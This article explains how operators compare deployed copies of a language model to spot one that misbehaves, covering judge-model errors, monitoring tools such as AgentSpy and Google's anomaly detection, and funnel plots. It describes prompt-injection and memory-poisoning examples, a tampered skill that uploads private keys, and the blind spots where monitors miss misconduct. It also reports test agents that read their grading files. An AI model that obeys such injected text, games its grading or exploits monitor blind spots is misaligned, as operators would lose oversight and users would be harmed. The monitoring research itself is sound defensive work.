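# Comparing deployed copies of an AI model to find one that misbehaves

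## How can copies of the same model come to behave differently?

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. Any computer with enough memory can load the file and run it, so a company that offers a model usually runs thousands of copies at once. One copy may answer a bank's customers while another edits code or books appointments. Comparing deployed copies means pooling the records of what they did and looking for a copy that behaves differently from the rest. Copies of one model should behave alike when given similar work, so one that does not may be leaking data, granting refunds without authority, or otherwise acting outside its instructions. Engineers monitor fleets of machines on the same reasoning, and health services compare hospitals and doctors, but the practice is new for AI models.

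An *instance* is one running copy of a model together with its own instructions, tools, memory and users. Many instances are agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines agents as systems built on a language model that perceive their surroundings, keep state over many turns, plan, and act through tools or messages to other agents. A *fleet* is all the instances of one model whose records an operator can compare. An instance's *deployment conditions* are the users, tasks, tools, instructions, hardware and surroundings it works with. Its *baseline* is the behaviour expected of a sound instance, which an operator can estimate from other instances, from the instance's own past behaviour, or from a copy the operator has reason to trust. Its *flag rate* is the share of its conversations or tasks that a reviewer, usually another language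 model, has marked as possibly outside its instructions. Many flagged conversations and tasks turn out to be harmless.

### Instructions, tools and memory

At each step, a model computes its next output from its weights and its input text, called the context. The context holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes the surrounding software has added. Two instances with the same weights but different contexts run the same calculation on different inputs, so there is no reason to expect the same result.

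Some studies have directly tested how much context matters. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) held the model fixed and gave it contexts of three grades, from vague instructions with weak tool guidance up to clear roles, typed tools and explicit guardrails. Better grounding in documents was associated with fewer invented facts, better guardrails with more resistance to manipulation, and clearer tool descriptions with better use of tools. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the test software, which produced both the context scores and the behaviour scores, so the strength of the link needs independent confirmation. Its direction is much less doubtful. Even a single added line can change a model's behaviour. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes telling its coding assistant to keep final responses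 to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, including one on which two Claude models scored 3% lower with the line in place, and withdrew it.

Unlike differences in instructions, which are present from the start, memory makes copies drift apart over time, even when everything else is equal. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) started thirteen agents on one model, Claude Opus 4.7, in identical copies of a small simulated island, with identical files and no assigned task. Every hour the software cleared each agent's context and restored the island, so that only the agent's own notes carried over. After thirty hours, twelve agents had written down a technique for jumping while moving. The thirteenth had not, never set foot on a raised platform,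 and spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground. Deleting the notes on a technique made an agent worse at the task that required it, and deleting a false belief improved performance, which is good evidence that the differences in behavior depended on the notes. Because the agents started out the same, the first differences presumably arose by chance, and memory then preserved and built on them.

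*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) compares how persona and memory affect an agent's behaviour. The agents all ran on one model, and each had a fixed persona in its system prompt and a memory it wrote itself. The researchers swapped either the persona or the memory between agents, then gave the recipients a battery of personality tests. Either swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor, with memory having a slightly larger effect. In the running simulation, an agent restarted with another's memory and conversation state behaved like that other agent from its next turn. All twenty pairs shared one simulated world and one donor, an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, so the 60% figure may not carry over to a setting such as a help desk. The experiment still lends support to the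 researchers' warning that a safety constraint that held on the day of deployment may weaken as the agent's memory fills up.

Long contexts have a similar effect within a single session. Bousetouane, citing earlier research, notes that models do not use all parts of a long input equally well. An instruction at the top may influence the model less after a hundred pages of tool output.

### Hostile text

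A language model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider who can place text where an instance will read it can therefore try to give it orders, an attack known as prompt injection. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three routes for the attack: the user's own message, a document the instance retrieves, and the output of a tool. Its example of a retrieved document is a product-review page whose hidden text claims that the user has authorised a tip and directs the agent to call its payment tool. Its example of tool output is an email search that returns a message asking the agent to delete a project folder. Both examples are illustrations in a position paper, not recorded incidents.

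An injection can affect later sessions if the instance copies the hostile text into its memory. Chu describes a document, found in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behavior weeks later in an unrelated session. One attack in Chu's survey planted memory entries in 98.2% of attempts, using only ordinary queries. This delay matters when comparing instances, because an instance may start behaving oddly in a month when nothing odd reached it.

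### Weights and serving software

The explanations so far have assumed that every copy has the same weights. Operators generally assume this too, and seldom check it. Zhang and colleagues list ways an attacker could make the weights differ on a live system, including compromising the update channel or the store of model files, and tampering with the environment in which the model runs.

Cost-saving by hosting companies is a more ordinary cause. Many businesses use openly published models through a host and see only the model's name. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the host may be running an older version, a cheaper substitute, or a quantized copy, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Copies spread over several hosts may therefore not all be the same model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's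 Llama models deviated from the published weights. Hosts also differ in how much context they accept and which safety filters they add, so *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats the provider and the time of measurement as part of what defines a service.

Even when every machine has the right weights, the software that feeds requests to the model and collects its output can go wrong. The best public account of such faults is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but the share grew after a routine load-balancing change and reached 16% in the worst hour. A separate fault made other servers occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

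The routing error is the more instructive of the two because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, some users had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing. In a comparison of instances, a sticky fault would be concentrated in particular instances, much as misconduct would be.

### Chance

A language model computes a probability for every candidate next word, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different draw early on can lead two copies to carry out the same task differently.

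Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much a model's behavior varies between runs by having six models each do 19 office tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, consistency between runs averaged 0.87 for the order in which a model called its tools and 0.69 for the details it passed to them, such as search terms and dates. The score for details fell to 0.52 on vaguely worded tasks. The final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. However, *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) also found that no two sessions were alike when seven models each attempted one simulation task three times with the same tools.

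Yagubyan's results also suggest that the order in which instances use tools is more useful to compare than the details. Variation in the details was mostly harmless, but runs were correct 90% of the time where the tool order was steady and 61% where it varied. Two sound instances will almost never produce the same text, so a difference in wording is very weak evidence that either is misbehaving.

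Operators can turn the random draw off and always take the most probable word, but answers may still differ. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different sum. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes this mechanism and credits it to He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an instance's answer can depend on other users' requests.

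### One instance, a subgroup or the whole fleet

These causes differ in how many instances they affect. A poisoned memory may belong to one instance, a faulty server affects the instances it serves, and a flaw from training is in every copy. The running example will be an invented fleet of 1,000 instances of one model working in customer service. Each handles 2,000 conversations a month, and the fleet-wide flag rate is 1%. That makes two million conversations and 20,000 flags a month, or an average of 20 flags per instance. A sound instance's count will vary somewhat from month to month by chance alone.

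| What happens in the invented fleet | Average flags per instance | Fleet-wide flag rate | Comparison that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 20 | 1% | None needed |
| One instance departs | 60 for that instance, 20 for the others | 1.002% | The instance against the others |
| 100 instances with a shared tool depart | 40 for each of the 100, 20 for the others | 1.1% | The group against the rest |
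| Every instance departs | 40 | 2% | The fleet against its past or a trusted copy |

When only one copy behaves differently, the difference barely shows in the fleet-wide rate. This is the main argument for keeping separate records for each copy, since a count of 60 stands out when compared with the counts for the other 999.

Whether the subgroup stands out depends on what its instances are compared with. Each of the 100 instances looks somewhat high compared with the whole fleet. But an operator who wants a fair comparison may compare each one only with others that have the same tool, and then none stands out because they all have about 40 flags. The operator has to compare groups, which requires knowing what the members have in common, such as a tool, a host, a server or a document they all retrieved. Operators often don't know this at first. In one fault described in Anthropic's account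 of the coding assistant, the software kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. Users saw forgetfulness and odd choices of tool. Engineers took over a week to find the cause, partly because so few sessions met the condition.

When every copy misbehaves in the same way, comparing them with each other does not help, and the operator needs an outside baseline. Comparing the fleet with its own past behaviour will reveal a sudden change, such as one caused by a new line in every copy's system prompt. To find a fault that was there from the start, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger) in the weights before they were copied, the operator needs a trusted copy of different origin or a standard of acceptable conduct that does not depend on the fleet.

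Copies can behave differently for several reasons at once. Anthropic traced complaints about its coding assistant to three separate changes, each of which affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Together, they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback.

In all of these comparisons, an unusual record may reflect unusual conduct or unusual work. The instance with 60 flags in a month might handle disputed refunds. Its customers would be angry, some would lie, and many would ask for things the instructions forbid, so its conversations would look suspicious more often even if it handled every one properly. But it could also reach 60 flags with the same customers as every other instance if it had begun to approve refunds it should refuse. Easy work can also hide misbehavior. If an instance's work is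 so easy that a well-behaved copy would collect only 5 flags, the instance could misbehave in 15 more conversations, have every one of them flagged, and still finish the month at the fleet's average of 20.

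## What do operators record and compare today?

To tell whether an instance's 60 flags came from bad conduct or from difficult customers, an operator needs a record of what the instance did, for whom, and why each conversation was flagged. For an agent, the usual record is the *trajectory*, a log of its reasoning steps, actions and tool results. Operators can derive several measures from it.

The simplest records count how often an instance calls each tool, refuses a request or needs a person to step in, and how much text and computing time it uses. These counts are easy to collect but ambiguous. A fall in refusals may mean that an instance has stopped enforcing its instructions, or that its customers have stopped asking for forbidden things. Security vendors already build alarms on such measures. Exabeam's *Seeing the Invisible*, a vendor's description of its own product, lists alarms for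 an unusual rise in one agent's blocked prompts, an agent's first use of a tool, and a model version other than the approved one. The first-use alarm compares an agent with its own past, so it doesn't require other copies for comparison.

The order of tool calls gives more information than the totals. Edit distance is a standard way to compare two sequences. It is the smallest number of steps an analyst must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Suppose one instance looks up an order, checks the refund policy and pays, while another looks up the order and pays. The distance between them is one step, but the missing step is the policy check. Edit distance therefore doesn't measure how serious a difference is.

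Operators can also compare the text itself. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings, and software can measure how far apart two instances' answers are. Operators don't have to decide in advance what to look for, but subject matter has a large effect on the numbers, so answers about shoes and answers about flights will usually be further apart than an honest and a dishonest answer about the same pair of shoes.

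All of these measures pick up differences of any kind. To look for misconduct specifically, operators use a judge model, a language model that reviews and marks the material used to calculate the flag rate. The judge model's errors affect any comparison of flag rates.

### Errors by the judge model

A judge can miss misconduct, and it can flag conversations in which nothing was wrong. An instance's expected flag rate depends on both errors:

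flag rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of conversations in which the instance broke its instructions, *s* is the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of sound conversations that it flags by mistake. Two instances with the same *p* will have different flag rates if the judge assesses one instance's kind of work more accurately than the other's. When misconduct is rare, nearly all conversations are sound, so even a small change in *f* has a large effect on the flag rate. The table applies the formula to three instances from the invented fleet, each with 2,000 conversations a month.

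| Instance | Conversations with real misconduct | Share of these the judge catches | Share of sound conversations it flags | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 80% | 0.6% | 20 |
| Typical conduct, in a language where the judge flags too much | 10 | 80% | 2.6% | 60 |
| Four times the misconduct, in a language where the judge misses most of it | 40 | 20% | 0.6% | 20 |

If an ordinary instance's rate of mistaken flags rises by two percentage points, it looks like the misbehaving one in the earlier example. A judge that misses most misconduct in some language also makes a misbehaving instance look average.

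Errors of this size are plausible. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared a judge model's labels with those of human annotators in ten languages and found disagreement rates above 5% in six of them. Disagreements were most common over privacy in English, and over jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) in every other language where the researchers tested it. These were safety tests, so the rate in ordinary customer conversations may be lower, and it counts both misses and mistaken flags. Still, an operator who uses one judge for a fleet that serves several languages should expect some instances to look worse than others solely because the judge's errors vary by language.

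An average across languages can hide an AI judge's poor performance in one of them. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 12 South Asian languages, used the older model GPT-4o to label answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Bilingual reviewers checked a 5% sample, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reasonable agreement, but the figure combines all the languages, and the judge could be much worse in one of them without changing the figure much. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers whether they validated the judge in every language they used it on, and whether they gave a confidence estimate for each. An operator comparing instances would need the same check for each main type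 of task.

If hostile text on a web page compromises an instance, it may also mislead the judge, because the judge reads tool outputs as part of the trajectory. The judge could then flag that instance less often than it should.

### How alike are repeated runs of one agent?

Even a perfect judge can assess only what the trajectory contains. When an agent runs a script, the trajectory records the command but not the files the script opens or the computers it contacts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tampered *skill*, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. The altered instructions tell the agent to run a script that uploads the user's private keys, but the trajectory shows only a single command that finished successfully.

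Their tool, AgentSpy, watches from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system in order to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. It then reduces each run to three lists: commands executed, files used and hosts (other computers) contacted. To compare two runs, it converts the counts in each list to proportions and computes

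similarity = Σ min(*a*, *b*) / Σ max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* and *b* are an item's proportions in the two runs and the sums cover every item in the list. If one run divides its file accesses equally between two files and another run opens only the first of them, the result is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33. Identical proportions give 1, and lists with nothing in common give 0. The final score is the average over the three lists.

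Bühler and colleagues gave 77 tasks to each of three recent models and ran each task three times. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, sets of three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.30 for sets that mixed in runs of a different task. Across all three models, the same-task set had the higher similarity in 92.2% of comparisons. The comparison was easy because the researchers paired each task with the one whose skill instructions were least like its own.

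A score of 0.60 is rather low for comparing deployed instances, because the runs overlapped only in part despite having the same model, software, task and starting state. The 0.30 also overstates how alike different tasks are, since every mixed set contained one pair of runs from the same task. Without that pair, the score for two runs of different tasks is roughly 0.15. Instances in a real fleet mostly do different tasks, so most of the differences between them will come from their tasks. Similarity scores can therefore help find odd behavior only among instances whose tasks closely match.

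When tasks do match, the method can be informative. In one task, the agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. Three runs with glm-5.3-flash passed every test, but one run's commands had a similarity of only 0.36 to those of the other two. That run found only approximate matches in a database of publications and went on to search Bing and DuckDuckGo, which its instructions did not call for. Two of the researchers inspected reports like this for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. In six, all with deepseek-v4-flash, the agent had read the files that graded its work. But if all three runs of a task open the grading files, the similarity score does not reveal it.

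AgentSpy also applies fixed rules to each run alone, such as a ban on reading private keys. In a separate test with planted attacks, the agent carried out 18 attacks and the rules caught 14. The rules raised no false alarms in the 32 runs where the agent carried out no attack. All four missed attacks changed a settings file in a way that would do harm only later. Fixed rules need no peers or baseline, but they only cover acts that someone thought to forbid. The similarity analysis compares runs with one another, which is close to a peer comparison, but every run took place in a laboratory under a single agent program.

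### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Commercial monitoring works on live traffic. Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, and in September it was still in private preview. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the logs of all sessions and pick out the unusual ones.
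2. A further analysis, which uses a language model, examines the unusual sessions, decides whether each is a threat and writes an explanation.
3. The deepest layer goes through individual tool calls, including the history of the values the agent passed to each tool.

The analysis runs on the agent's logs, separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down. It also cannot be relied on to stop an action already under way.

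Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. It produces no errors and breaks no explicit policy, but the statistical layer flags the volume and repetition of the calls. The language model then reads the exchange and identifies it as systematic scraping.

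The example shows why operators need to combine the layers, since a call count alone could not distinguish scraping from a stocktake. It also shows that finding something unusual in a session does not always mean the instance is unusual. Here the user was unusual, but the agent did what the user asked, and any other copy might have done the same.

Google's system assesses each session, so an operator who wanted to compare instances would have to add up the findings for each one. Google Cloud does not say whether the statistical layer learns what is usual from other agents or from the agent's own past, and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Hodoscope, a research tool, does compare groups of agents with one another. In Google's system, the language model examines only the sessions that the statistical layer passes to it, which limits what the system can find. If the statistical layer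 passes on 80% of harmful sessions and the language model identifies 90% of those, the system finds 72%. The statistical layer is most likely to miss misconduct that looks like routine work, such as a single improper refund.

### A proposed stability index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes combining twelve measures into one score, the Agent Stability Index. The measures fall into four groups: response consistency (weighted 0.30), tool use (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25) and "behavioral boundaries" (0.20), which covers the length of answers, new types of error and how often people override the agent. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index is the weighted average over a window of the latest 50 interactions, and drift counts as detected when the index falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

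The index uses the first 20 interactions of the same workflow as its baseline, so it compares agents with their own past, not with their peers. The baseline would be faulty if the workflow went wrong from the start. A workflow that moved on to a new kind of work could also appear to drift while every agent in it behaved properly.

Rath states the weights and the threshold without deriving them. The paper also uses other cut-offs, 0.85 for detectable drift and 0.70 for the drifting systems in its comparison of performance. If an agent's tool use changed completely, so that all three tool measures fell to 0, while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75. That is not below the threshold, so it would not trigger an alarm. In practice the other measures would probably fall too, but a monitor for misconduct should react to a complete change in tool use even if nothing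 else changes.

The evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows and no live deployments. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, and human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Part of that rise is built in, because the rate of human intervention is one of the twelve measures that define drift. The simulation's assumptions also determine how its agents deteriorate. Rath's twelve measures are useful things to record, but the index still needs testing on real agents, including some that are known to misbehave.

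### Who holds the records?

An operator also needs access to the records, and usually several organisations hold parts of them. A developer that serves its own model receives the text going in and out, but often cannot tell what a tool did inside a customer's systems. A cloud host can observe running programs and network traffic. Usually only the customer can find out whether, for example, a refund was owed. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Even if the bank is willing to pay for complete logs, the data are spread across parties that do not share them.

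This division makes peer comparison difficult. A customer that runs five of the 1,000 instances in the invented fleet can compare each one with only four others, so it cannot easily tell whether 60 flags is a lot. The developer may have access to all 1,000 but not know which ones handle disputed refunds. Permissions can also limit comparison. Google's scanner works only if its service accounts are allowed to read the stores that hold an agent's logs, and agents that do not meet the technical requirements never appear in its list of agents to monitor.

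Misconduct can also occur in the interactions between agents, where separately run monitors are unlikely to find it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) constructs a scenario with 45 agents. One monitor records a rate of 13% where 12% is normal, only 1.1 standard deviations above the expected value. Another records 19% where 18% is normal. Neither would justify an alarm. The joined records show that agents are passing cases round in circles. The rate of circular escalations is 18%, with 40,500 interactions where 12,150 would be expected, a difference of 4.2 standard deviations. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how common the problem is, but the reasoning is sound. To detect a loop that runs through several agents, an operator must be able to follow a case from one agent to the next, which requires records that identify the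 case in the same way everywhere.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a shared format for agents' logs that would record which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. To compare instances, operators would also need the logs to include the task, the language and the version of the instructions, because without these nobody can tell which instances are similar enough to compare.

### Cost and privacy

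Recording and reviewing everything is expensive. Real-time classifiers that check a model's output for policy violations can add more than 20% to the cost of running it. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and using heavier analysis only on the small share that looked risky, which is similar to how Google's layers work. People must still review what the software flags, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

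To save money, they suggest borrowing two practices from network security: keeping only a sample of records and monitoring high-stakes deployments more heavily. Both make sense for an organisation's overall safety, but both make it harder to compare instances. Network engineers may log one packet in 1,000. Keeping the same fraction of the invented fleet's two million conversations would leave 2,000, which is enough for a rough estimate of the fleet-wide flag rate but is only two conversations a month for each instance.

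Uneven monitoring also creates false differences between instances. If a judge reads every conversation from an instance that checks loans but only a tenth of those from an instance that summarises meetings, the loan instance will collect about ten times as many flags for the same conduct. Dividing the flags by the number of conversations the judge read corrects this if the tenth was a random sample. If software chose the riskiest tenth, the summarising instance will look worse than it is.

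Privacy limits what an operator may pool. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection requires customers to store the full text of prompts and responses, which may contain medical details, account numbers or trade secrets. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a related service that looks for signs of attack, such as a command that searches for passwords. The service processes data in memory and keeps them only when it finds an incident. This works for a monitor that checks each event alone, but comparing an instance with its peers also requires records from instances that behave properly, which such a system discards.

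As a compromise, each customer can keep its conversations and share only totals for each instance: conversations, flags received and calls to each tool. An entry of 60 flags in 2,000 conversations does not reveal what anyone said. But a fair comparison needs those totals broken down by task and language, and a narrow enough category may contain a single identifiable person. The recipient also cannot read the 60 flagged conversations to check whether the judge was right, so the customer would have to.

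## How does a comparison with peers single out one instance?

An operator who has only totals for each instance can already make the simplest comparison. A sound instance in the invented fleet should collect about 20 flags a month from its 2,000 conversations. If every conversation has the same 1% chance of drawing a flag, and one flag doesn't make another more likely, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is

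√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.5

where *n* is the number of conversations and *p* is the flag rate. Nearly all sound instances will land within two standard deviations of the average, which means between 11 and 29 flags. An instance with 40 flags lies 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and one with 60 flags lies 9 above.

A count of 40 is therefore very unlikely to be luck. A sound instance has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching it in a given month. The bell curve puts that chance at about 1 in 300,000, which is too low because counts of rare events have a longer tail on the high side. An operator with 1,000 sound instances would see a count of 40 or more about once every 20 months.

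Simply ranking the instances by flag count would be a worse method, because one always ranks first even when all are sound. In a fleet of 1,000 sound instances, the top one will typically have about 36 flags by chance.

### The funnel plot

Health services have the same trouble with league tables of hospitals. Putter, Eikema and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking survival outcomes*, describe the funnel plot as the standard alternative, and use it to compare centres that transplant blood stem cells. Each centre is a point on a chart, and curved lines show how far chance alone might carry a sound centre from the average. Hirsch, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots*, list four components, which an operator could carry over to a fleet of AI instances:

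- The *indicator* is the outcome of interest, on the vertical axis. For an instance, it could be the flag rate.
- The *target* is the value expected of a sound member, often the average of all members. In the invented fleet it is 1%.
- The *precision* is how accurately the records measure the indicator, on the horizontal axis. Here it depends on the number of conversations that the judge model reviewed.
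- The *control limits* are the bounds beyond which a member counts as unusual.

For a flag rate, the limits are approximately

*p* ± *z* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for limits that should contain 95% of sound instances, and 3.09 for limits that should contain 99.8%. Because *n* is in the denominator, the limits draw closer together as records accumulate, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

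| Conversations reviewed | Expected flags | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.6% to 1.4% | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A flag rate of 2% is unremarkable for an instance with 200 reviewed conversations but well outside both sets of limits for one with 2,000.

The choice of limits affects how many false alarms to expect. Hirsch and colleagues imagine 1,000 providers, all performing normally. The 95% limits would wrongly mark 50 of them as unusual, 25 at each end, and by the same reasoning the 99.8% limits would mark two. Tighter limits catch more misconduct, but an operator who investigates 50 sound instances every month will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

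Even the stated percentages are approximate. *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, a study of hospital death rates, found that a sound provider's true chance of falling outside the limits depends on how the analyst calculates them, and that this chance can't exactly match the intended figure because counts are whole numbers. In the invented fleet, the upper 99.8% limit falls just below 34 flags. A sound instance should exceed that limit 0.1% of the time but would actually do so about 0.26% of the time, so an operator would see two or three false alarms a month at the upper end instead of the expected one.

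The same limit lets moderate misconduct through. An instance whose true average has risen from 20 flags a month to 30 will still get fewer than 34 in about three months out of four. Pooling several months of records would help, as long as the instance's behaviour and work stay much the same over that time.

Putter and colleagues plot the ratio of observed to expected events instead of a rate. An instance with 40 flags when 20 were expected has a ratio of 2. If every instance has the same target, the same instances stand out on both plots. The ratio becomes useful when an operator calculates a different expected count for each instance.

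The baseline usually comes from the members under comparison, including any that misbehave. Hirsch and colleagues call this a fundamental paradox of profiling, since the more the divergent members shape the model of normal performance, the harder they are to detect. In a fleet of 1,000, one bad instance has a negligible effect, because a count of 60 raises the average from 20 to only 20.04. For a customer with five instances, one count of 60 among four of 20 raises the average to 28, and the bad instance then appears about 6 standard deviations high instead of 9. An operator can avoid this by leaving each instance out of its own baseline or by using the median.

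Hirsch and colleagues met a more serious difficulty when they applied the plot to real prescriptions. They examined 152,583 prescriptions from 56 neurology and psychiatry practices in the German state of Saarland, and measured the share in the least favoured of three categories in a national assessment scheme. About a quarter of the practices lay above the upper limits. It seems implausible that so many were prescribing abnormally, and the researchers suspected overdispersion, meaning that sound practices differ by more than chance. The formula above allows only for chance, so an operator who applied it to instances with different customers and tasks should expect many apparent outliers too.

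### Comparing whole records in a fleet of machines

A flag count reduces a month of work to one number, and it depends on a judge that knows what to look for. Engineers who monitor machines can compare whole recordings instead. Hendrickx, Meert and colleagues (2019), in *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines*, set out a method with four steps:

1. Compare every pair of machines. Software puts their measurements on a common scale and calculates how far apart the two recordings are.
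2. Cluster the fleet. Each machine starts in a cluster of its own, and the software repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. It then splits that cluster again wherever the distances indicate clearly separate groups.
3. Score each machine by the share of the fleet outside its cluster. In a fleet of ten, a machine in a cluster of eight scores 0.2 and a machine on its own scores 0.9.
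4. Display the recordings, distances, clusters and scores, so that an engineer can check why a machine scored highly.

The method needs neither a history of normal behaviour nor a description of the fault. But it assumes that most machines are healthy, that all of them operate in similar conditions (at the same speed, for example), and that their surroundings affect them in similar ways.

Hendrickx and colleagues tested it on ten electric drivetrains, each a motor turning a second motor as its load. They added a resistor to two of the drivetrains to imitate an unbalanced power supply. The method flagged a machine as faulty if its score exceeded two-thirds in five consecutive half-second windows. They compared it with a simpler rule, similar to control limits, that flagged a machine when one feature of its electric current lay too many standard deviations from the fleet's average. The table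 gives each method's best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of faulty windows caught. A perfect score is 1.

| Scenario | Comparing whole current waveforms | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 820 revolutions per minute, with load | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 820 revolutions per minute, no load | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 1,500 revolutions per minute, with load | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 revolutions per minute, no load | 0.92 | 0.42 |
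| Speeding up from rest, with load | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Speeding up from rest, no load | 0.81 | 0.54 |

These scores overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because the table shows the best setting for each scenario and an operator would have to choose one without knowing which was best. The waveform comparison still does fairly well with a single setting. A clustering threshold of 0.9 gives 0.78 or better in every scenario except the one where both methods failed. Another version of the framework, which compared how the frequencies in the current changed over time, was more sensitive to the threshold. In one scenario, raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cut the score from 0.92 to 0.21.

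Both methods failed at 1,500 revolutions per minute under load because the fault barely shows in the current at that speed. A comparison of AI instances would also fail if the misconduct left no trace in the trajectory. The raw size of the current was useless in every scenario because it differed more between healthy machines than the fault changed it in any one machine. The researchers had to find a measurement that was similar across healthy machines, and operators of AI instances need to do the same.

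The assumption of similar conditions is the hardest to carry over, and it holds only roughly even for machines of one design. NASA's *Anomaly Detection in a Fleet of Systems* points out that delivery trucks of the same model differ in manufacture, parts and use. In a second set of tests, which used vibration measurements, Hendrickx and colleagues left one drivetrain out of the speeding-up scenarios because its controls were set incorrectly. That drivetrain had no planted fault, but its recordings would presumably have looked abnormal beside the others.

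Instances of a language model differ far more than this. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 splits evenly between refunds, bookings, technical support and sales, and the clusters match these four kinds of work. Each instance then has 75% of the fleet outside its cluster, so all 1,000 count as anomalous under the two-thirds rule. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest dividing a mixed fleet into comparable subsets before applying the method. This would also reduce the computation, since a fleet of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs to compare and each subset of 250 has 31,125.

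### Comparing how systems respond to their conditions

Systems can also follow the same rule while operating in different conditions. Two healthy aircraft on different flights will fly at different angles to the oncoming air, but the relation between that angle and the aircraft's mass, its control settings and the air pressure should be the same for both. In *Scalable Anomaly Detection in Large Homogenous Populations* (2013), Ohlsson, Chen and colleagues look for the few systems in a large population where that relation is different.

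Their method describes the relation with a set of coefficients, each of which says how strongly one condition affects the outcome. Every aircraft *i* has its own coefficients *θᵢ*, and the fleet has common coefficients *θ*. The software chooses all of them together to make this total as small as possible:

squared prediction errors + *λ* × Σ distance(*θᵢ*, *θ*)

Giving an aircraft its own coefficients always improves the predictions a little, because the extra coefficients can fit the random noise in its data. The second term adds a penalty for every departure from the common values, and *λ* sets the size of that penalty. For most aircraft the improvement is too small to offset the penalty, so their coefficients equal the common ones exactly. The few aircraft that keep different coefficients are the suspected anomalies. If *λ* is zero, every aircraft looks different, and if it is large enough,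 none does.

This shortcut avoids having to fit the model to every possible set of suspects. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three aircraft from 200.

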